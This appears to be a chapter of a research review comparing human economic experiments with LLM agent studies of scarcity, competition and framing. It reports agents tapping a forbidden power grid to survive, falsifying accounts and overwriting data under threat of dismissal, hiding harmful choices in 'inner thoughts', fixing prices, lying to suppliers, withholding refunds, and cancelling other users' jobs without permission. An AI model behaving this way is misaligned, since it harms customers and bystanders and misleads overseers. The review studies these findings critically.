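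Stating the goal stopped most of these pointless payments, which suggests that some models had been guessing what the experimenter wanted. Most models still didn't respond to the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at 10% risk to paying its full share at 90%. When the researchers asked separately which option paid more, several models answered correctly but kept contributing the same amounts.

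In the original experiment, which had the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it every time at both levels. The human success rate therefore changed by 50 percentage points and the model's by 0, a response gap of −50 points. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the level of risk, because the model's groups did much better than people at 90% but gave up almost half of what they could have expected to keep at 10%.

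A fixed contribution is also fragile. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always missed the target, although they would have reached it by repeating their previous payment. When one copy of Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents paid exactly their share, which left no margin for a partner that stopped paying early.

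### When survival is at stake

In the games so far, the worst an agent could do was take too much or contribute too little. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) adds an option that harms outsiders. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, transfer power to each other, or tap a forbidden grid that yields 10 units at once. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it directly harms people and is a major ethical violation.

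The game had three levels of supply. At the lowest, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two, they began with enough power to last the whole game, so they did not need the battery or the grid. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and some of their 570 runs tested a possible remedy.

They sort the models into three types. "Ethical" models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. "Exploitative" models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, tapped it often at every level of supply. "Context-dependent" models tapped it more when power was scarce. They class Qwen2.5-72B as both exploitative and context-dependent. Its four agents tapped the grid 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, the count rose from 18.0 to 21.0.

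Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the eleven models broke the rule. The models that broke it most often already did so without scarcity, and scarcity made the problem worse. Assuming all four agents survived all 13 turns, which gives 52 chances to act, Qwen2.5-72B used the grid on about 38% of its turns when it needed no extra power and about 60% when power was scarce. Testing only the scarce condition would have made the shortage look responsible for all of these violations.

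The average number of power transfers was effectively zero across the models, and only about half of the agents that behaved ethically survived, although they could all have lived by dividing the battery evenly. The lack of transfers is weak evidence of selfishness, because an agent could transfer power only if it and the recipient had both moved to a particular room, and at the two higher levels of supply no agent needed a transfer. It is more telling that agents took too much from the battery at the lowest level, where restraint would have been enough to keep everyone alive.

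Smaller studies point in a similar direction. In *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a robot controlled by a language model and two simulated humans each started with 15 units of food that nobody could replace. The DeepSeek-R1 robot averaged 4.33 ethical violations, such as deception, per run, compared with 0.33 for o4-mini and none for GPT-4o. Each model had only three runs. The robots also tended to die with plenty of food left. GPT-4o's lasted two days on average and died with 12 of its 15 units uneaten, so the study may show more about whether a model keeps its robot fed than about how it behaves when food runs out.

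MoralSim (Backmann et al., 2025) places two classic games of cooperation and defection in business situations, such as deciding whether to honour a contract or protect customers' privacy. Mohammadi and Yavari cite it as evidence that agents resort to defection when their survival is threatened.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also tested the threat of dismissal. Four models from 2025 prepared a company's annual accounts after a warning that consecutive losses would lead to their removal. In the two profitable years, all 40 reports were accurate. In the third loss-making year, 14 of 20 reports showed a false profit, and some of the agents also overwrote the original data. Because the comparison is between profitable years and loss-making ones, part of the effect may come from reluctance to report bad news rather than from the threat.

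There are no human experiments on threats to survival, so the closest comparison is with the Namibian herders. Among them, too, scarcity seems to have increased harmful behavior that was already present. But the herders gained nothing by destroying what others had, whereas tapping the grid kept an agent running.

There is little evidence about newer models. Rehm's fishery is the closest to an update, but it has no forbidden resource. The server tests included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but didn't threaten anyone's survival. We therefore can't tell whether the most capable current models would still tap the grid.

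### Are the agents playing a part?

A language model doesn't get hungry, and its training data includes many stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on. If a prompt casts it as a desperate survivor, it may write what such a character would do. It may also recognise an experiment and behave as the experimenter seems to want. In either case, its choices might reveal little about how it would act in a real hospital.

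One of Rehm's experiments strongly supports this objection. Agents voted on a law that would remove one member so that the others had enough fish. In the harshest version of the lake, 34% voted for their own removal with no addition to the prompt. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest instead lowered it to 2.5%. If changing one sentence can shift the result this much, neither figure measures a settled attitude to survival.

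However, the character an agent adopted mattered only when the sacrifice had a purpose, so the agents weren't just obeying the sentence in the prompt. When fish were plentiful and a removal would have saved nobody, support for self-removal varied by at most 9 percentage points, whichever of these sentences the prompt contained.

The objection also applies strongly to some of the evidence from Lu and colleagues. In a second test, they gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas and asked for two answers to each: one to show users and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. But asking for a hidden thought practically prompts a model to write a story about a machine with a secret. Not all models respond that way. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in only 2.9% of its hidden answers and refused to answer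 about a third of the time. The false accounts are better evidence, because those agents used their tools to change a report and nobody had asked them for a hidden motive.

Suspicion of being tested should explain an agent's good behaviour better than its bad behaviour. DECIDE-SIM's prompt states that tapping the grid is a major ethical violation, which makes the test very obvious. An agent that noticed would have a strong reason to leave the grid alone, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's clean record may not carry over to a less obvious situation. Suspicion is a less plausible explanation for Qwen2.5-72B tapping the grid 31 times per run. That model might have treated the simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt, and the results can't rule that out.

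The objection is much weaker against the less dramatic experiments. The energy-reserve experiment gave agents only meter readings and asked them for four numbers, with no villain to play and no obvious moral choice. Nine agents that all send their jobs to one server are not acting out a survival story either. Huynh and colleagues checked for something similar in the collective-risk game. Their original prompt named the type of game and said that the group "must" reach its target. When they removed this wording, most of the models still contributed when there was no risk.

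Comparisons within one simulation also remain partly valid. Every agent in DECIDE-SIM read the same story, so the story alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B used the grid more when supplies were low. But the shortage may have made the story more dramatic, and a model might respond to the drama instead of the need.

For someone deploying an agent, whether it is only playing a role may matter less than it seems. A deployed agent also learns about its battery, budget and instructions by reading text. If a company tells an agent to keep its own service running and the agent plays that role faithfully, it will drain a real reserve just as it drained the simulated one. The distinction matters more for norms, because a norm that belongs to the role can disappear as soon as the prompt assigns a different one.

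*The Energy Society* (2026) makes scarcity less fictional by giving agents a limited budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents stop operating when their tokens run out, so thinking at length uses up the resource that keeps them going. Smaller models coped unexpectedly well. When the agents competed, they sometimes used their recommendations to one another for their own benefit.

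## Competition among people and among agents

Competition takes several forms, and each gives people different reasons to treat others badly. Buyers may bid for the same house, which goes to whoever offers the most. Salespeople may compete for a bonus that only one can win. Two shops may sell the same drinks on the same street. When a clinic has few appointments left, patients may each send their own AI agent to book one.

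These situations also differ in who gains from restraint. A buyer who bids less than the others loses the house, while a shop that keeps its prices high helps its rival at its customers' expense.

### Bidding against rivals

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared bargaining with a simple market in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*. In the bargaining sessions, people played the ultimatum game. In the market sessions, nine proposers each offered a share of a sum to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest offer. The eight losing proposers got nothing, and if the responder rejected the offer, nobody got anything.

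Bargaining differed between the four cities. The differences in offers were small compared with those among Henrich and colleagues' fifteen societies, but responders in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana rejected offers significantly more often than responders in Tokyo and Jerusalem. In the markets, however, competition drove the winning offer up to practically the whole sum within five or six rounds in every city. This similarity also makes translation and local procedures less likely explanations for the differences in bargaining.

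Such lopsided results are common. According to *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998), experimental markets usually settle at the competitive outcome within a few rounds, even when one side gets everything.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that people with an unchanging dislike of inequality could split a sum fairly evenly with one partner and still bid all of it away against rivals. The market sessions alone are therefore not enough to conclude that these people didn't care about fairness.

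### How a dislike of inequality can produce both results

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player wants money but also dislikes earning less than others and, to the same or a lesser degree, dislikes earning more. If x stands for earnings, the utility of player i in a group of n players is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × (1 ÷ (n − 1)) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × (1 ÷ (n − 1)) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far each other player j is ahead of player i, and the second adds up how far each one is behind. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages. The weight α is how much player i minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. These weights can differ between players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead of one partner is equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to the partner. At β = 1, the player would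 be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game receives an offer of s, a share below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if:

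s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α ÷ (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer. The lowest acceptable share is 20% with α = 1/3 and one third with α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α becomes. Responders also accept every offer of half or more, because they would lose too much by refusing.

A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half even if the responder cannot reject the offer. A proposer with a lower β offers the least the responder will accept, so even a selfish proposer offers a third to a responder with α = 1.

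In the market sessions, nine proposers compete to divide $10 with one responder. If the winning proposer keeps w dollars, where w is at most 5, the responder gets the rest and each losing proposer earns nothing. The winner and the responder have $10 between them whatever the winning offer is, so a loser is behind the nine other players by an average of 10/9 dollars, and losing is worth −10α/9.

The winner earns w, is behind the responder by 10 − 2w and is ahead of eight losers by w each. Winning is therefore worth w − α(10 − 2w)/9 − 8βw/9. Subtracting the value of losing gives:

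advantage of winning = w × (1 + 2α/9 − 8β/9)

Because β is below 1, the expression in brackets is always positive. A proposer would therefore rather win than lose as long as the offer leaves them any money, however much they dislike inequality. If all nine offer $9, each has a one-in-nine chance of winning, and a proposer who raises the offer to $9.01 is certain to win for one cent more. The same reasoning applies to every offer below $10, so the bidding stops only when at least two proposers offer the full $10.

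No single proposer can make the outcome equal, because holding back only lets another proposer take the deal. A dislike of being behind even makes winning more attractive, since α, which measures that dislike, enters the gain from winning with a plus sign.

Competition among responders has a similar effect. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1997 experiment in which several responders competed to accept one proposer's offer. By the fifth round, the average responder would accept less than 5% of the sum, and 71% would accept an offer of zero. Refusing a low offer is pointless if another responder will take it. Fehr and Schmidt caution that this was a small study and the only one of its kind.

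### When fairness can still affect a market

The model also predicts that fairness will matter despite competition when one of the competitors can undo an unfair result. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a version of the market in which the winning proposer may withdraw the offer, leaving everybody with nothing. A proposer who had offered 90% of the money and strongly disliked having less than the responder might do so. The responder might therefore prefer an even split to a higher offer that the proposer might withdraw, and proposers would have less reason to outbid each other. Selfish proposers would never withdraw, so this version would distinguish them from fair-minded ones.

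Labour markets have a similar feature, because workers who may have to accept a low wage when competing for a job can respond by working less hard. An employer who expects this may pay more than competition requires. Customers who think a price is unfair usually can't retaliate in a comparable way, so fairness should affect the prices of goods less than wages.

But this shows only that extreme market results are compatible with a concern for fairness. Purely selfish proposers would also bid away the whole sum, so we can't tell from the market sessions whether the participants cared about fairness. Nor do the sessions favour Fehr and Schmidt's model over other accounts. For example, *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* (2005) applies a rival model, egocentric altruism, to data from both kinds of competition. The way people in the four cities bargained when they had one partner and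 no rivals is better evidence that they cared about fairness, or at least expected others to.

The winning bid in an auction is weak evidence of whether an AI agent's fairness norm still holds under competitive bidding. To test that, an experimenter has to give the agent a chance to act on the norm, such as an option to withdraw or an ultimatum game after the auction.

### Contests and moral behaviour

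Competition might also make people behave less morally. In one experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when trading in a market than when deciding alone. Later studies used other designs and got mixed results. To find out how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to propose online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, as reported in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They ran 45 of these, chosen at random, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them, about 400 per design.

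The experiments tested the same question in very different ways. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could lie. Everyone earned 10 pence per reported answer, and those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, some of them for a £10 prize that one person in 25 would win, and then divided 50 pence between themselves and a charity. A third gave out symbolic medals for performance, then let players pay to raise or lower what others in their group received.

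On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (−0.086 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If the measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who did not compete would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. On the same bell-curve assumption, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A team that ran only one of these experiments could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, however many participants it had.

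Even the small average is somewhat uncertain. In four designs, the share of people who dropped out differed between the competitive and ordinary versions, and excluding those designs shrinks the estimate to −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect. All the experiments were online, among strangers and for small sums, so they can't show how people behave when a career depends on winning.

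Some designs also change what people gain by behaving badly. Someone who lies about the puzzles earns 10 pence for each extra answer in the ordinary version, but in the competitive one the same lie may also win 70 pence. People might therefore lie more because the reward is larger, even if their attitude to honesty hasn't changed. Giving less to charity after a contest is better evidence of a change in attitude, because the choice about the 50 pence is the same in both versions. However, winning a prize could also affect generosity.

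Huber and colleagues compared the 26 designs in which bad behaviour could help someone win with the 19 in which it couldn't. The effect of competition didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but they had too few designs to detect any but a large difference. The human benchmark is therefore a weak tendency to behave worse under competition, and it depends heavily on the details of the experiment. An agent that was honest alone but deceptive as soon as it had rivals would be reacting more strongly than people did in most of these experiments, though a fair comparison would have to test both with the same design.

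### When cooperation between sellers harms customers

Language-model agents can also respond to competition by cooperating with their rivals. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, in which each player chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. In a two-player example, each agent earned:

payoff = own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

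This formula can describe two sellers whose goods cost nothing to make and sell for 15 minus the total quantity sold. If both sell 5 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Both would earn more if each sold 3.75 units, but then either could earn even more by selling additional units. The table shows the results for the sellers and their customers. The customers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

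| Quantities sold | Price | Sellers' profits | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.00 | 25.0 and 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.50 | 28.1 and 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 3.75 and 5.625 | 5.63 | 21.1 and 31.6 | 43.9 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and the agents came to cooperate by restricting output. Both began at an output of 5. One dropped to 4 in the next round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one player jump to 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back.

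When the sellers cooperate, they gain 6.3 between them, but their customers lose 21.9 because they pay 50% more and buy a quarter less. Cooperation is a success here only if we count the sellers alone. Two human managers who reached the same result by agreement would be fixing prices.

The second game in the study has a similar problem. Agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. In equilibrium, two agents that each value the whole network at 2 would each bid 0.5, get half the capacity and gain 0.5 after paying their bids. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but gain 0.9 each. The network's operator loses the 0.8 that they save between them.

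Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that fairness is central to their cooperation. One agent that had bid 0.1 against a rival's 0.2 wrote that it hoped the rival would match its bid and equalise their profits. But a preference for equal profits should persist in the last round, and these agents abandoned it. In the Cournot game, one agent raised its quantity slightly in round nine and played the most profitable response in round ten, the last. Agents also stopped cooperating abruptly when one valued the goods much more than the other. This pattern looks more like the strategic cooperation that Affonso found in Gemini 3 Pro, which also ended in the last round.

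Yao and colleagues' prompt for the network game also encouraged cooperation. It explained that everyone would profit if all players lowered their bids, set cooperation at low bids as the goal and advised punishing a rival who exploited it. When the prompt instead told an agent to maximise its profit for the current round only, play moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents in larger groups behaved erratically when they could see only the total of all choices, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own profits. The study therefore shows that Gemini Pro can sustain this kind of cooperation when the prompt suggests it, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do so unprompted.

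### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives agents more freedom in its Vending-Bench simulation, where a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

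Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

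The price cut follows the same logic as the bidding in Roth and colleagues' markets. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle to attract customers from both rivals. Even a seller who cared about fairness might do that when the alternative is losing the sale. The broken promise is harder to excuse, because the competition didn't require GPT-5.6 Sol to propose the price floor.

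Keeping the promise would not have been admirable either, because an agent that honours a price floor costs its customers money out of loyalty to its rivals. Breaking the promise saves customers a cent but misleads the rivals. An experimenter who counted every kept agreement as prosocial would give the highest score to the cartel whose members stuck most closely to their agreed prices. The decent course here is to refuse to fix prices and then to compete honestly.

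Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to figures from TechCrunch that TechFeed repeats. Claude Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 also started wholesaling without instructions and offered rivals discounts if they let it set their retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

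Other models have formed cartels too. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price-fixing in the Arena. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models, and no longer lied about refunds.

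It is less clear that competition caused the misconduct. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* states that models misbehave more in the Arena than when they run a business alone. That is partly true by definition, since an agent without rivals cannot form a cartel. A better test would compare acts possible in both versions, such as lying to suppliers or withholding refunds.

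The agents may also have treated the simulation as a game in which ruthless play hurts nobody. Retail Systems adds that the models knew they were in a simulation, but Andon Labs' co-founder replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from real business. The game explanation would be weaker for an agent whose real job was to set prices, since its instructions and sales figures would look much like those in the test. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's own tests, published days before the Arena result, had found Claude Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings can be right, because a model may be honest in an ordinary audit and dishonest when its task is to make money against rivals.

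There is also no data on how people behave in the Arena. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in the version without rivals, but that figure reflects business skill and can't be used to estimate how many people would have joined the cartel.

### Training a model to win over an audience

All of these experiments change the situation but not the model. Companies can also change the model itself by training it on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets, where the models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

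For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular pitch and the reasoning that preceded it, a method they called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. The researchers used the same methods for the elections and social media posts. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each problem.

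| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| False campaign claims | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social posts encouraging harm | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
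| False claims in social posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Most problems became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The increases sound larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is still a serious change for a company that publishes thousands of posts, but more than 95% of Qwen's posts contained no disinformation.

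Persuasiveness and dishonesty did not always increase together during training. After training with text feedback, Llama's social posts beat those of the untrained version in 52.4% of comparisons while making fewer false claims. In sales, Qwen became more misleading but won only 50.5% of comparisons, hardly better than before.

The experiment also involves less competition than its subject suggests, because both pitches came from the same model and no rival adapted its message in response. A monopolist who trained a model to maximize sales might get similar results. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might also come from fine-tuning in general. Still, real people shared some of the simulated customers' tastes, preferring the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

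A model that undercuts rivals because its prompt describes a market may return to its earlier behavior once the market is gone, but one that has learned to exaggerate will keep doing so in its next task, at least when the task is similar. El and Zou found these problems with products, candidates and stories that the models had not seen in training.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents can interfere with each other without trying to beat anyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups of users who share a limited resource. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests. They tested up to five models from 2026 in 77 scenarios, covering a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar and group orders or bookings.

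In one scenario, four researchers have 92 computing jobs that need 288 million tokens, but they share a budget of 100 million. Each agent knows how important its own user's jobs are from that user's message. The agents can message each other, start jobs, and cancel or shrink any job, including other people's. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would produce.

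The table shows average results for two Claude models. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the routine patient they displaced.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

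When the agents sharing the computing budget could not talk to each other, their scores fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. For group orders and bookings, the researchers checked whether the final order met one user's particular request, such as to pay more than an equal share so that others could pay less. A coordinator met the request about twice as often as a team did.

Much of what went wrong came from agents doing nothing, rather than from agents grabbing what they could for their own users. An agent that never starts a job fails its own user as well as the group. In the larger computing teams, most agents never acted. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 25% and 10% did.

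Some agents in the clinic seem to have been too considerate. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on a waiting list or self-care advice. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information that came through other callers and to finish booking before ending the call. Opus 5's teams rose to 95%, above the coordinator's original score, so the agents had already been able to do the task.

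In the group bookings, timing was a large part of the problem. The user's request almost always reached the agent responsible for the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed sessions with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the same sessions were rerun without the rule. Since the rule gave the agents no new reason to be generous, the improvement is good evidence that unread messages caused many of the failures.

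Some of the agents' behaviour looks self-serving. Whichever model took part, an agent made a change that went against the user's request in at least 65% of group bookings. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' sessions. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, so it was partly judging copies of itself, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also couldn't show that either behaviour caused the poor results.

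The comparison with a coordinator is not entirely fair to the teams. A coordinator works for every user, so it can drop one user's job for a more valuable one without being disloyal. A separate agent that did this would give up something its own user had asked for. We also don't know how human assistants would have done. Four assistants with four employers might well finish less of the important work than one office manager who sees every request.

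A group's score also may not reflect how its members treated each other. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5's agents never did. Sessions with this interference usually scored higher than sessions of the same scenario without it, so an experimenter who looked only at the total value of the work would have mistaken the interference for better cooperation. Opus 5's teams also spread the finished work more evenly among users than Sonnet 5's or the GPT models' teams did.

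## Wording, framing and the size of the stakes

Framing changes how a game is described without changing the players' options or rewards, whereas scarcity and competition change what players can gain or lose. A selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should therefore defect however the game is framed.

Players can have good reasons to pay attention to a game's wording. Ockenfels and Schier (2020), in *Games as frames*, point out that wording gives clues about how others will behave. Someone who cooperates only with cooperators has to guess what the other player will do, and the wording can help because both players have usually read the same description. A frame can also suggest which norm applies, as when the Orma recognised their village collection in a public goods game.

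### What a name does to people

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. Players cooperated more when it was called the Community Game. People who knew the players greatly underestimated the effect of the name when predicting their moves, and the players' reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

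A game's name probably affects cooperation mainly by changing what players expect of each other. In a later experiment, people again cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players could choose or when they moved one after the other. If the word "community" simply made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too.

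The effect of a game's name on cooperation isn't dependable. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a game in which one player contributes first and the others follow. People contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about each other. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), covers two studies and reports the lowest contributions when the game was named after a community and the players were called first and second movers. The leaders gave less, and the followers gave less in response. So a model that cooperates more in a "Community Game" resembles the people in only some of these experiments.

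### An option to take money

The available options can also suggest a norm. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave pairs of students $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away up to $5, and 71% gave something. In a second group, where dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only 35% gave anything. In a third group, where they could take up to $5, 10% gave anything.

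Letting dictators take money adds options as well as changing the frame. But a dislike of inequality can't explain the result. A dictator who gives $1 because a split of $9 and $6 is more equal than $10 and $5 should find taking $1 even less attractive, since that leaves $11 and $4. List suggests that the added options change what seems expected, because keeping everything is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game but looks restrained when taking is possible.

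What players considered acceptable also depended on where the money came from. In a fourth group, both players earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Two-thirds of these dictators neither gave nor took anything, although they could have taken $5.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, repeated the basic comparison with students in the Czech Republic. The proportion who gave fell from 64% to 42% when taking was possible, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An earlier replication they cite found a drop from 74% to 34%. Abraham and Krčál also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. The average answer was a gift of about €1 when taking was not possible and a loss of about €0.70 when it was, which supports List's explanation.

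The drop was smaller, from 50% to 43%, when recipients had chosen to enter the game. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version gives a steadier measure of generosity because it resembles asking for help, but their sample was too small to show that the two drops differed.

### Business meetings and conversations between friends

An early study by Lorè and Heydari (2024) used four games to test whether changing the story around a game affected how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later compared two of the study's five stories, a meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. They recalculated the story's effect from cooperation rates read off the published charts, without running new trials.

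The table shows the rates in two of the games. In Prisoner's Delight, a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Prisoner's Delight, business | Prisoner's Delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

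Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report that the story about friends raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points across the four games, with a pooled robustness score of 0.783, where 1 means that the story made no difference. But they had shrunk every effect by 30% as a precaution. Before that adjustment, the average increase was 44 points, the robustness score works out to about 0.69, and the simpler stability score described earlier would be 0.56.

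GPT-3.5 was the most stable of the three models, but mostly because it defected under both stories, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting only lost it points. GPT-4 did not make that mistake, but in the prisoner's dilemma it went from never cooperating under one story to almost always cooperating under the other.

That reversal isn't necessarily a fault. Friends who want a compromise are likely to cooperate, so the story gives much more information about the other player than a name like "Community Game" does. A person who follows a norm of treating friends well might also switch. But the result shows that GPT-4 can't be described as simply cooperative or selfish on the basis of one story. The models tested are now outdated.

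### Moral words and bullet points

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played each other under one of three descriptions of the game. The standard description called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised one described them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The third described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

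The researchers also varied two features that should matter less. Each agent had the persona of a strategic player trying to maximise its long-term payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as ordinary sentences, a bulleted list or a table, and they also varied the format of the record of earlier rounds. The table below shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

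| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Layout of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

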